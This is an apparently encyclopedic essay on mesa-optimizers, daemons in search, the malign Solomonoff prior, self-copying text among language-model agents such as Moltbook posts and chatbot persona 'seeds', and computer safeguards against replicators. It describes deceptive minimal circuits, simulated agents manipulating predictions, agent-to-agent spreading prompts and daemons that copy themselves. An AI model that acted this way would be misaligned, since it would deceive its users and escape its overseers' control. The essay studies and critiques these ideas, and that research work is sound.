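| Preference for short programs | More likely | A search routine is a compact substitute for a long list of actions |
| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Rules worked out during training are quicker to use |
| Memory that lasts between steps | More likely | The program has time for longer computations |
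| Search already built in, as in chess programs | Less likely | Learning to search adds less |
| Need to predict people | More likely | Code that models goal-directed behaviour could be reused |
| Training by small improvements | Less likely, unless a partial search routine already helps | Training may never reach the complete routine |

If a mesa-optimizer arises despite a penalty on running time, the penalty favours one that pursues a convenient stand-in for the training objective, because working out the real objective from scratch takes longer.

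### Evidence from trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of examples. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and thought one would be hard to recognize, because "optimizer" has no precise general definition and researchers could see little of how networks work inside.

In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network with no built-in planning routine that had been trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and found representations of where the player and the boxes would go later. Changing these representations changed the network's moves. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network played better when it had extra computing steps before moving. In the same year, researchers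 at Anthropic reported that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyming words internally before it starts writing a line of verse, and that suppressing the chosen word makes it write a different line.

These results are good evidence that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but weaker evidence for mesa-optimizers in the full sense, because neither shows a network with a separate objective that conflicts with its training objective. In Sokoban, the learned plans helped the network do what it was trained to do.

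Some critics doubt that ordinary training favours internal search, because rules of thumb usually take less computation and a network can do only a fixed amount for each output. That objection is weaker now that developers train models to reason at length before answering. These models can compare alternatives across many steps, although much of the comparison happens in text that people can read.

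### Features that trap a search

Something without plans can also steer a search. Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, compares gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to a ball rolling down a hilly landscape, where position represents the network's settings and height represents its error. The method uses only the slope where the ball is, so a small bump can hide a steep drop just beyond it. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows the one that pushes more effectively, and that bump continues to steer it. Over a long run, the ball therefore tends to end up beside features that keep it close to them and away from competing features. Wentworth calls these features *demons*.

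A programmer soon built a toy model to see whether this could happen in a simple function. It has one main coordinate, x0, and sixteen others:

```
error = −x0 + ε · (x1·S1 + x2·S2 + ... + x16·S16)
```

Each S is a fixed pattern of hills and valleys made from five sine waves, and ε is 0.0025. The first term gives the landscape a constant downhill slope toward larger x0. The strength of pattern S7 depends on x7, so if its ridges deflect the ball toward larger x7, the pattern grows and deflects the ball more strongly. Once x7 reaches 400, a part of S7 with a slope of 1 can cancel the main downhill slope.

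In the published run, x0 rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and by step 4,000 the ball was stuck in a valley. The programmer called the model contrived because its formula guarantees that moving in certain directions strengthens certain patterns. A reader reproduced the behaviour with only one extra coordinate, and the programmer then found that some random seeds did not produce it. One commenter still suspected that the ball had caught on the first ridge at an angle to its path, without any competition between patterns.

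The Alignment Newsletter pointed out that demons resemble local minima, the familiar problem of a search getting stuck where every small change makes the error worse. Wentworth answered that a demon needs competition between features, and a landscape where a bump that steers the ball now will probably still steer it further on. He didn't know how to measure that property of the landscape. Someone training a network can also go back to a saved version or start again from a different point, which a ball can't do.

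His clearest real cases come from biology. Chemical reactions tend to run toward states of lower energy, but barriers slow them down. Early in the history of life, some chemicals happened to raise and lower those barriers in ways that produced more of themselves. Some genes make offspring more likely to inherit them than other variants. A gene on the Y chromosome that leads to more sons can spread until the species runs short of females and dies out. In both cases, a replicator exploits the search.

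### Whether the smallest program can contain a daemon

If daemons arise because a search favours short programs that run for a long time, selecting for little computation might keep them out. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so its size limits how much it can compute. Christiano guessed that the smallest one could not be a daemon, because a daemon that predicts well only to survive must work out that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict, and it would also never decide to stop predicting well.

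He could not turn this into a proof because "daemon" had no exact definition, and a daemon's code might be so scrambled that no efficient method could extract the useful part. A proof would only have to show that a smaller circuit exists, but the most natural way to do that is to construct one.

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments. If the task is to leave as many descendants as possible, the smallest successful circuit might pursue food and allies directly, because working out how each meal affects the number of grandchildren takes extra computation. It would keep pursuing them in a world where they no longer led to descendants. Christiano accepted the point and distinguished daemons whose goals happen to lead to good performance from daemons that perform well as a means to something else. His argument applies at most to the second kind. He thought the first kind was much more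 likely but easier to deal with by testing in a wide range of situations.

Hubinger (2019) then argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the latter kind could get in. With enough different tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples", a table of ready-made answers becomes too large, and the smallest circuit may have to learn a policy from the examples and then run it. The circuit is small, but the policy it learns need not be small or fast. If the learning method picks a deceptive policy for one of the tasks, the smallest circuit for the whole collection behaves deceptively on that task.

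Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that the best circuit would need to learn anything, since a good policy written in directly should be faster. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where a general search method should beat any collection of stored answers. Another reader noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit learns. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, there is a single combined task with the same property. The rest of the argument depends on whether such a set exists. A later commenter, apparently Christiano, still called the argument a reasonably convincing "no", but left open whether a search for small circuits can itself cause deception or only fail to stop it when something inside the circuit does more searching.

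### Simulated worlds inside a search over all programs

Christiano's best-known example of a daemon comes from a search with no limit on computation. The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, is a way of assigning a probability to any string of symbols before seeing evidence. It considers every program that prints the string and adds up their weights:

```
M(s) = sum of 2^(−length of p in bits), over all programs p that print s
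```

The Solomonoff prior gives a program twice the weight of one that is one bit longer, regardless of running time. To predict the next symbol, one compares the weights of the possible continuations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that no computer can calculate the prior exactly and that its values depend on the choice of programming language.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument in detail. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and some of those universes may develop intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere might be using the prior to make decisions, and that the prior includes the program simulating their universe. They could then place accurate predictions of that person's observations in an easily described part of their universe, such as one location read at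 regular intervals. Once these predictions had given their program more weight, they could change them just before an important decision. If the decision were which program to write and run next, they might steer it toward one that served them.

A simulated universe has to be about as short as an honest program to compete with it. Xu estimated that a universe like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a very simple rule, might need only 16 bytes for its rule, its starting pattern and the place to read. He gave a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million bytes to describe someone using the prior for an important decision. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because he guessed that intelligent life could grow from an 8 by 8 block of cells.

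The inhabitants also have an advantage over honest programs because they can ignore worlds where their influence would be worthless. Xu supposed, again as a guess, that they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight there by 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, which offsets the penalty for a program 30 to 40 bits longer than the honest one.

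Xu answered several objections:

- A program that predicts honestly and then turns against its user seems to need extra code for the switch. It doesn't, because the inhabitants decide to switch, and the program only describes their universe.
- Rival universes might cancel each other out. But one very simple universe could outweigh the others, or a hundred equal rivals could each intervene in 1% of cases.
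- Simulating other universes would cost the inhabitants a lot of computation, even though the prior ignores running time. Xu conceded that this might put them off, but thought that influence over many universes could be worth the cost.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he did before but does not accept it. He had thought that if the prior gives weight to being in a simulation, a sensible person should too. He changed his mind because the prior does not account for its user being a physical machine inside the world it is predicting. It can therefore assign a low probability to the user's actual situation and give too much weight to strange explanations of it.

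Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's argument that the real world and a simulated copy of it need programs of similar length, so a trillion copies would together far outweigh the original. The argument works only if singling out one copy takes few bits. Picking one item from a trillion generally takes about 40 bits, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of a trillion. The copies together would then weigh only about as much as the original.

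Wyeth also lists what the simulators' universe would need, including simple laws, intelligent life that evolves early, a strong wish to influence other universes and a great deal of computing power. The hypothesis becomes less likely each time an important moment passes without interference. He guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

One reader proposed replacing the prior with one that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. This version makes only a limited number of mistakes more than any good program in the set. Another reader replied that a daemon could save its mistakes for when they matter. The limit can leave room for this, since giving only 1% probability to what actually happens adds log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the loss, so a total limit of 1,000 bits permits about 150 such errors. However, a limit on running time would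 exclude most simulations of entire universes, and any real search has such a limit. Matolcsi (2024) argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* that the worry doesn't depend on this particular prior and follows from a more general argument.

On a real computer, an interpreter like Tierra's could keep simulated inhabitants from directly affecting anything outside their simulation, but it could not protect someone who acts on their predictions.

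### How daemons differ from replicators

A daemon persists, even as a single copy, because the search that produced it scores it well. A replicator needs no score and persists by making copies faster than it loses them, as the Google soups showed. A system's owner can remove a daemon by deleting the network and changing the training, but must find every copy to remove a replicator. A daemon requires a powerful search over programs complex enough to pursue goals, while a 64-byte tape is more than enough for a replicator if the tape can write to its neighbours.

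A daemon becomes a replicator if it can store files and start programs, and if extra copies would help it reach its objective, as they would for many objectives. Its survival then no longer depends on the original score, and the copies that spread best may become more common whether or not they still serve the daemon's objective.

Many evolutionary searches copy high scorers automatically, so candidates gain nothing by carrying their own copying code. In the Z80 experiments with polynomials, that code took up space and made programs worse at the task. If candidates can overwrite each other, however, a good score does not guarantee survival, and the solvers in that experiment that could not copy themselves eventually disappeared.

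EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, rated its own rules of thumb. One rule raised its rating by inserting its name as the creator of other rules that had proved useful. It benefited from those rules' usefulness much as a parasite uses its host's copying code, but it didn't copy itself or pursue a goal.

A replicator becomes a daemon, in Yudkowsky's broad sense, when selection gives it the ability to search for ways to reach its own goals. Human evolution is the only clear case. None of the replicators in Tierra, Avida or the Google soups is known to compare possible actions against an objective. Nobody knows how large a program would have to be to do that and still copy itself.

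## Text that gets itself copied by language models

Text can be copied without containing any copying code if its reader can also write. Language models can do both, and people now run them as *agents*, programs in which a model reads text, chooses an action and carries it out with tools such as a file editor or a web connection. Agents often read what other agents have written. If some of that text leads agents to copy it to places where more agents will read it, the agents and their files could act as a soup whose replicators are made of ordinary language.

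### How the parts correspond

| Part of a soup | Counterpart among agents |
|---|---|
| Program | A piece of text, such as a post, a request or the description of a character |
| Processor | The language model that reads it |
| Shared memory | Files, posts, messages and the notes that agents keep between sessions |
| Mutation | Paraphrase, when a model passes the text on in its own words |
| Scarce resource | Readers' attention and space in the *context*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once |

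The shared memory can arise without anyone planning it. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

The comparison between text and programs is looser. Much of what agents post does ask for action. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Manik that 18.4% of posts on one network for agents contained language urging readers to do something. But a Tierran processor runs whatever instruction comes next, while a model may ignore a request. A text therefore multiplies only if

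```
(readers of each copy) × (chance that a reader passes it on)  >  1
```

A text that one reader in a hundred passes on needs more than a hundred readers per copy.

The model does almost all the copying, as the language did in the Forth soup, where one byte was enough to make a replicator. The text can still count as a replicator despite this dependence. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism reproduces without help from its surroundings, and that viruses use their host's entire copying machinery.

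A reworded sentence usually still makes sense, while most random changes to machine code, like those in Tierra, break it. Paraphrasing also isn't random, because a model tends to rewrite a text into the kind of text it already produces. *Cognition spaces* (2026) includes a similar bias in a mathematical model of phrases and stories that spread among people and language models. The more often an agent has encountered a phrase or story, the more likely it is to write something with a similar meaning.

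Researchers have deliberately built prompts that spread from agent to agent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these prompts kept spreading even as their content changed. One message began as a call for AI rights, but after several transmissions only the idea of a chain of minds remained.

Descent is hard to prove because when two agents write similar texts, one may have copied the other, or both may run on a model that tends to write such text anyway. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could trace copying in their soup by attaching a tracer token to every byte. Internet posts have no such tracers, so researchers have to look for wording that two agents would be unlikely to produce independently.

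### Chatbot personas that users reposted

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes text that spread with people's help. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In reply to a reader, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

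In a typical case, a user announced that a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running the model GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a persona. The user then posted texts the persona had written, often about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Some users also posted *seeds*, prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others kept or shared *spores*, records of one persona that let it continue in a new conversation or on another company's model.

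Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. She thought the most likely cause was an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although it restored the model a few days later.

Seeds come closest to being working copies. When Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5, they produced the right kind of persona about half the time. A short text can therefore carry a persona, or at least its general character, from one conversation to another. But she did not follow any seed from user to user, so nobody knows how many copies a seed produced or whether later copies kept the changes that people and chatbots made. The evidence of copying is anecdotal and comes from cases that one person found by searching for them.

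Some of her evidence suggests that copying was not the main cause. The themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that others had published what they took to be their own discoveries. One reader added that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from a different company, showed a similar fascination although its training data probably ended before the April boom. If the themes did arise independently, the models' own tendencies repeatedly produced the personas, much as the same short copiers kept appearing in the Forth soups. The decline after GPT-4o's withdrawal fits this explanation, although a parasite would also decline if it lost its main host.

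Text could also pass from one model to the next through training. Lopez writes that many of the longer posts were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models, and she recommends that AI companies leave such material out. A generation would then last as long as it takes to develop a new model. Her evidence doesn't show whether any persona has been inherited this way.

### Copying on a network for agents

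Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Its agents typically ran on the OpenClaw framework, which wakes an agent every four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post. OpenClaw agents store their personality and memories in files, so text from the site can persist between sessions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted over two million registered agents and described the network as having no human users in the loop.

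*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages, and the most common message appeared 2,623 times. Holtz reports that the seven most common messages made up 16.1% of the total, but the counts he lists for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5%.

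These figures measure repetition, but they don't show who copied whom. One person's script can post the same message thousands of times without any agent having read it. Several of the most repeated messages promoted cryptocurrencies. Holtz could not tell whether some other repetitive text was coordinated spam or came from models stuck in a loop.

He also concluded that agents copied messages word for word instead of adapting them, which would leave no variation for selection to act on. His evidence is that only 0.20% of the pairs he sampled from the distinct messages shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. The test is weak because it compares random pairs. If 4% of the distinct messages were paraphrases of a single original, only 0.16% of random pairs would both come from that family. A smaller family would be almost undetectable, as would one whose members expressed the same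 idea in different words.

Text had little chance to spread through replies. Each comment received 0.07 replies on average, so even if every reply had repeated the comment above it, the number of new copies would have shrunk to about a fourteenth at each step. Posts had more readers, since each drew 7.7 direct replies on average, but reading them seems to have had little effect on what agents wrote. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study in which agents that commented on a post did not move closer to its content in their later writing, which the researchers called "interaction without influence". An average could hide a rare text with a strong effect, but it suggests that most posts left no descendants.

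### Who started the popular themes

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the network, including Crustafarianism (a religion based on crustaceans), claims of consciousness and hostility to humans. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post irregularly. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts by the average time. Scores below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and scores above 1 suggested human prompting.

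Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with irregular accounts. The theme of hostility to humans began with an account in the middle range but became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

Text can become common among agents without passing from one to another. Agents on Moltbook called their owners "my human", and the phrase appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown. But it was also in the instruction file that Moltbook supplied to agents, so they could have taken it from there without seeing one another's posts.

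Timing is a crude guide to who wrote a post. An agent that posted exactly every four hours during Li's fourteen days, apart from one 44-hour gap for the shutdown, would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap. Li's other possible signs of human involvement, the wording of posts and the profiles of owners, were not associated with timing. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but other evidence also points to human involvement. According to Li, security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time, and journalists found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

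The comments on Moltbook need not all have been written by people. *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial in which the writer asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments resembled the others. This single trial can't show whether the agent picked up the style from the site or would have written that way anyway.

### A search for chains of copies

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for text that passed from one agent to another on Moltbook and then onward. They started with about 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026 and removed those mentioning a token at the centre of a spam campaign, which left about 700,000. A keyword filter and then a language model picked out about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts at self-spreading text. The researchers then searched for related posts that shared a link or unusual name, contained the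 same run of ten words, or had a similar meaning.

In nearly every group of related posts, one or a few accounts had written most of them. The most prominent group invited agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts, which posted at equal rates and probably belonged to one operator, wrote the great majority of these posts. Some other agents followed the invitation, but the researchers found no sign that their posts persuaded anyone else, so the invitation apparently spread for only one generation. Activity soon died down after the seven accounts stopped posting.

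Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One account still wrote most of the posts, but more agents joined in, and they continued for a short time after that account slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that contained the religion's installation instructions. The movement was also famous outside Moltbook, so some owners may have signed up their agents after reading about it.

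The researchers concluded that self-spreading text had probably not succeeded on Moltbook. Their method would work best on text with explicit instructions to repeat it. It could miss a story or phrase that agents passed on without such instructions, especially if they reworded it.

### Whether any of these texts is a replicator

Hintze's experiment is a useful standard because it tested inheritance directly. Each of his small language models writes out a text that, when run as a program, builds the next model and trains it to write out the same text. He sampled 20 offspring texts in each of three generations, and 43 of the 60 were exact copies. In a version with room for harmless changes, one offspring text had a misspelled word. All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. An AI model wrote the first text at Hintze's request, so this was a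 seeded run.

No documented case outside a designed experiment meets that standard, or even the simpler one that copies produce further copies. Lopez's seeds could work when someone pasted them into a chatbot, but she didn't trace successive generations. The Moltbook invitation failed at the second generation. There were many duplicated advertisements, but nobody has shown that one copy led to another.

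The sceptical explanation is that people did the copying. One of Lopez's readers argued that users drove the process and the model amplified ideas they already had. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which describes a similar search in wording very close to Lopez's, refers to "humans posting on behalf of AIs". On Moltbook, the largest groups of copies depended on a few operators and their scripts.

Human involvement alone would not rule out replication. Another of Lopez's readers compared the seeds to chain letters, which depend entirely on people to copy them but multiply because of what they tell their readers to do. Selection can act on a text only if its wording affects how many copies are made. This happens when readers decide what to pass on, but a script set to post a message 2,000 times will do so whatever the message says. Most of the copying on Moltbook appears to have been scripted. Lopez's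 seeds may have spread through readers' choices, but her cases don't include the counts needed to check.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same personas, called earlier discussion of them as parasites "fairly descriptive" and asked what the idea predicts. One prediction is that versions which readers pass on more often should become more common, and that copies of those versions should also be passed on more often. A researcher could test this on archived posts by excluding accounts that post on a fixed script, then tracking small differences in wording from one author to the next.

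## Computers designed to prevent or detect self-copying programs

Researchers who looked for self-spreading text on Moltbook didn't run the site, so they had to work from archived posts. Someone who owns the computers can also choose a substrate on which programs cannot complete some step of copying, or let programs run freely and check whether any copy themselves.

To multiply, a program needs its own code, a place to write a copy, and a way to get the copy running. Common safeguards interfere with different steps:

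| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for code and data | Running a copy that a program has just written | Compilers, updates and plug-ins need an exception |
| Memory protection | Reading, running or overwriting another program's memory | Programs have to pass data through the operating system, which is slower |
| Bounded loops | Copying that takes more steps than the limit | Rules out general-purpose interpreters and other programs with no known limit on running time |
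| Types that forbid duplication | Keeping a value while also passing on a copy of it | Ordinary sharing and backups need special permission |
| Copying only through a permissioned service | Placing and starting a copy without approval | Somebody has to approve copies, and a fault in the service affects every program |

### Testing the safeguards against known replicators

In every soup that produced replicators from random code, the simulator ran code that programs had just written, so separating code from data would have stopped all of those replicators.

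Stopping a program from reading its own code would not be enough. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, now called the second recursion theorem, that lets a program work out its own text without looking at it. Take any computable rule g that accepts a program's text and an input y. The theorem guarantees a program e that behaves as if someone had handed it its own text:

```
e(y) = g(e, y)
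```

To build e, let fill(p, q) be the text of a program that runs p with q already supplied as its first input. Let p be the program that takes x and y and computes g(fill(x, x), y). Then e = fill(p, p), because

```
e(y)  =  p(p, y)  =  g(fill(p, p), y)  =  g(e, y)
```

If g ignores y and returns the text it receives, e is a quine. The two-line Python quine works the same way, with the string `s` in the role of p. Marion writes in ERCIM News that the theorem and Turing's universal machine are at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

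But the theorem covers only a program's output and doesn't guarantee that the output will land in memory that the computer executes. A designer who wants to prevent replication should therefore control where programs can write and what the computer will run, since hiding programs' code achieves little.

Memory protection can exclude parasites, but it prevents replication only where programs cannot obtain new memory. Tierra's version restricted writing but not execution, which let parasites evolve, while Avida's stricter version excluded them. Programs could still replicate in both simulators because they could request a new block of memory for their offspring. BFF does not allocate new memory, so a program copies itself by overwriting its neighbour. If each BFF tape could write only to itself, no tape could copy itself.

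Bounded loops don't prevent all self-copying. Each BFF run already ended after 8,192 steps, and the palindromic copier needs only 256. A limit below 256 steps would stop that copier, but not the two-byte pattern in 8080 code or the one-byte Forth copier, neither of which has a loop. The simulator ran programs repeatedly, so limiting the length of each run doesn't limit the number of copies.

Some programming languages have *linear types*, which require a program to use each value exactly once, so the compiler would reject a routine that reads a value and leaves the original in place. None of the experiments used such a language, but Fontana's Turing gas suggests that checking the programs would not be enough. The identity function, which took over that gas, uses its input exactly once and would pass the check, yet it multiplied because the collision rule did the copying. If each collision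 had used up both functions, the total could only have fallen. A ban on duplication therefore has to cover the system's own rules as well as the programs. It also has to cover text, since a program could otherwise duplicate its code as ordinary data and then have the system run it.

A permissioned service is the strongest of the five if it is the only way to make a running copy. In Avida, a permission check on `h-divide` would have stopped all 914 replicators that C G and colleagues found. But in the Z80 soup, copiers evolved a different method when researchers disabled the block-copying instructions.

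Even if a computer has only one service for producing programs, its security depends on the programs allowed to use that service. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), an early formal study of the subject, describes a modified C compiler that added a hidden way in for its author whenever it compiled the login program. It also added the same behaviour to any new version of itself that it compiled. A check on who is allowed to produce programs would not detect this, because compilers are supposed to produce programs. Cohen's remedy was to write a login program and a compiler so different from the originals that the modified compiler could not recognize them in the time it takes to run.

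### A universal computer without self-replication

These safeguards restrict ordinary computers. The universal cellular automaton that Cotler and colleagues constructed makes replication impossible from the start. It is a row of cells in which Turing machine heads, each a simple processor, move along and rewrite symbols. A cell holds a symbol, possibly a head, and an arrow showing which way a head last left that cell. Two rules isolate the heads:

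- A head halts if another head is next to it.
- A head halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow shows that a different head has been there.

The system is universal because a lone head can carry out any computation. When there are several heads, a head halts if it meets a neighbour or reaches a neighbour's trail. Each head therefore always stays between the starting positions of the heads on either side, and no head can create another.

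In their proof, Cotler and colleagues count replication as non-trivial only if a pattern keeps changing for at least two steps and appears in ever more copies, each going through the same changes. A cell in their system can change only if a head is in it or entering it. With ten heads, at most twenty separate patches can be changing at any moment, so the number of copies is limited. If the row starts with an endless repeating series of heads, the isolation rules prevent a disturbance from spreading far into it, and the definition excludes patterns that were already repeating there.

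The central claim therefore holds for the system as the paper describes it, but the printed update formula seems to contain an error. Read literally, the formula puts a halted head into an empty cell whenever the head beside that cell moves away from it, which contradicts the paper's diagram. Adding the missing cases and letting each cell respond to cells two places away instead of one gives the intended behaviour.

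Whether a cellular automaton that can compute anything must also support self-replication depends on what "compute anything" means. Cotler and colleagues distinguish *local* universality, the ability to run any single computation in some region, from *global* universality, the ability to imitate every other cellular automaton with the same number of dimensions, cell by cell. They prove that every globally universal automaton supports self-replication. Their example of a universal automaton that does not is only locally universal.

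Their definition also excludes copies that don't change. If one head wrote the same sentence along the row forever, the sentence would remain only text, like a quine's output, and would not count as a replicator.

The system would be severely limited as a design for real computers. It prevents replication by forbidding any processor from using another's results, so a thousand processors could never work on one problem together. It does show that computing power alone is not enough for replication, which also requires a way to create or recruit processors.

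### Whether prevention holds one level up

A single head in that system can still simulate Tierra. It would store the soup as symbols in its row of cells and run the programs in turn, as Ray's simulator did on a single real processor, and parasites could evolve as before. Cotler and colleagues discuss a related case, in which one automaton simulates another more slowly as the simulated area fills up. The simulated replicators slow down as they multiply, so the copies don't meet the definition because they don't repeat the same changes at the same speed. This matters mathematically, but parasites that don't meet the definition can still fill a computer's memory.

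Permitted interpreters are a problem for every safeguard in the table. An interpreter carries out instructions that it reads as data, so permitting one creates a new substrate with its own rules. Cohen observed that a virus cannot infect an interpreter that never changes, but that programs written for it can infect one another. His example was processor microcode, which may be fixed even though the machine code it interprets can carry viruses. Similarly, a list of approved fingerprints can include an interpreter without covering the scripts it runs.

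Virus reports illustrate the point. Virus Bulletin (2000) gave this breakdown of reports in its October issue:

| Type of virus | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Script | 71.4% |
| Macro | 22.4% |
| Windows file | 5.7% |
| Boot | 0.5% |

Scripts and macros, which run in an interpreter or an office program, made up nearly 94% of the reports. Because one successful script can produce thousands of reports, these figures don't measure how many kinds of virus there were, but they indicate that much of the copying had moved to a layer above the processor's own code.

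Cohen reduced the problem to three properties. A virus can spread to everyone connected by sharing if users share information, if they can pass on what they receive, and if recipients can treat information as a program. Removing any one of them limits the spread, but each removal has a price:

- **No sharing.** Isolated groups of users can't infect each other, but they also can't use each other's work.
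- **Limited passing on.** The system could label every file with the number of times its contents have changed hands and refuse to use anything above a limit. If a file at distance 8 enters a process at distance 2, the process moves to distance 9, and so does everything it produces. Tracking this exactly is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Practical versions have to overestimate, and Cohen argued that the system then becomes less and less usable for sharing.
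- **Limited interpretation.** A mail system that can only display messages can't spread a virus by itself. But almost any system for developing software needs general interpretation.

A rule that lets programs read untrusted data but not run it doesn't avoid this choice. Cohen pointed out that the rule can't be enforced if trusted programs are free to interpret what they read. A language model that acts on the posts it reads is one such program.

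He also tested real systems. In 1983, with the administrators' permission, he put a virus into a Unix computer inside a new program for displaying file structures. In each of five attacks he gained full rights to the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. In 1984 he tested a Univac computer that enforced military secrecy rules, under which information could move only to equal or higher levels of clearance. These rules kept secrets from leaking, but his virus could still spread upward from one level to the next without breaking them.

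### Why no algorithm identifies every virus

If prevention costs too much, the owner can look for replicators instead. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already proved that no procedure can do this perfectly. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. Suppose that a procedure D always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program is a virus. Somebody could then write:

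```
program CV:
    if D(CV) reports "virus":
        exit
    otherwise:
        copy CV into another program
```

No procedure D can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, because a program CV can run D on itself and act on the result. If D reports that CV is a virus, CV exits without copying itself, and if D reports that CV is harmless, CV spreads. D is wrong in both cases.

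Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Evans takes an arbitrary program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary files so that P can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The new program infects a file only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem.

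A single virus can be impossible to detect without error, even for someone who has a sample and understands it completely. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2009) describes one that carries a subroutine and runs it on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the program exits. Otherwise it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. For any proposed detector, one possible version of the virus carries that detector as its subroutine. That version exits if the detector reports a virus and spreads if it doesn't, so the detector is wrong about it. The paper's definition of a virus includes programs that only produce themselves, so its results also apply to replicators that never infect anything.

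These proofs rule out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector can still be right about nearly every program people encounter, and as Evans notes, its makers choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer viruses. Some errors don't matter. For example, *An Undetectable Computer Virus* points out that nobody would object if a scanner flagged a program that fails to spread only because the scanner flags it.

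Undecidability also depends on unlimited memory and running time. Evans observes that a real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could run a program until it halted or repeated a state. This is impractical, since 16 kilobytes of memory have 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states. But the Google soups stopped every run after a fixed number of steps, so a researcher can determine exactly what a tape does to a particular neighbour by running the pair. The remaining uncertainty comes from the number of possible neighbours, not from the halting problem.

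The contradictory virus also has to be written by someone who knows the detector, and a replicator that has just arisen from random code would contain such a trick only by an extraordinary coincidence. Cohen dismissed the possibility that a virus could arise spontaneously, comparing it to monkeys typing at keyboards. The comparison is reasonable for his own viruses, which had to find and modify files on a working operating system, but not for Amoeba, where about one random program in 10,000 could replicate.

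### Signals and their errors

A practical detector can look for the effects of copying, follow where code came from, or run a program to see whether it copies itself:

| Signal | What it misses | What it flags wrongly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility of the whole memory | Rare replicators, and copies that each look different | Order from other sources, including many legitimate copies of one program | Compressing the memory repeatedly |
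| Origin tracing | Copies that a program calculates instead of copying | Popular software, which spreads widely for good reasons | A label for every byte or file |
| Copy test | Replicators that copy to a shifted position, copy only sometimes, or behave differently in a test | Programs whose later copies fail, and software that people intend to copy itself | Dozens of runs for each program |

Measuring compressibility takes little computation, but it detects a replicator only after the replicator has taken over. On a commercial computer, thousands of identical copies of approved software would keep the score high. A replicator that encrypted each copy with a different key would barely raise the score, because encrypted data looks random.

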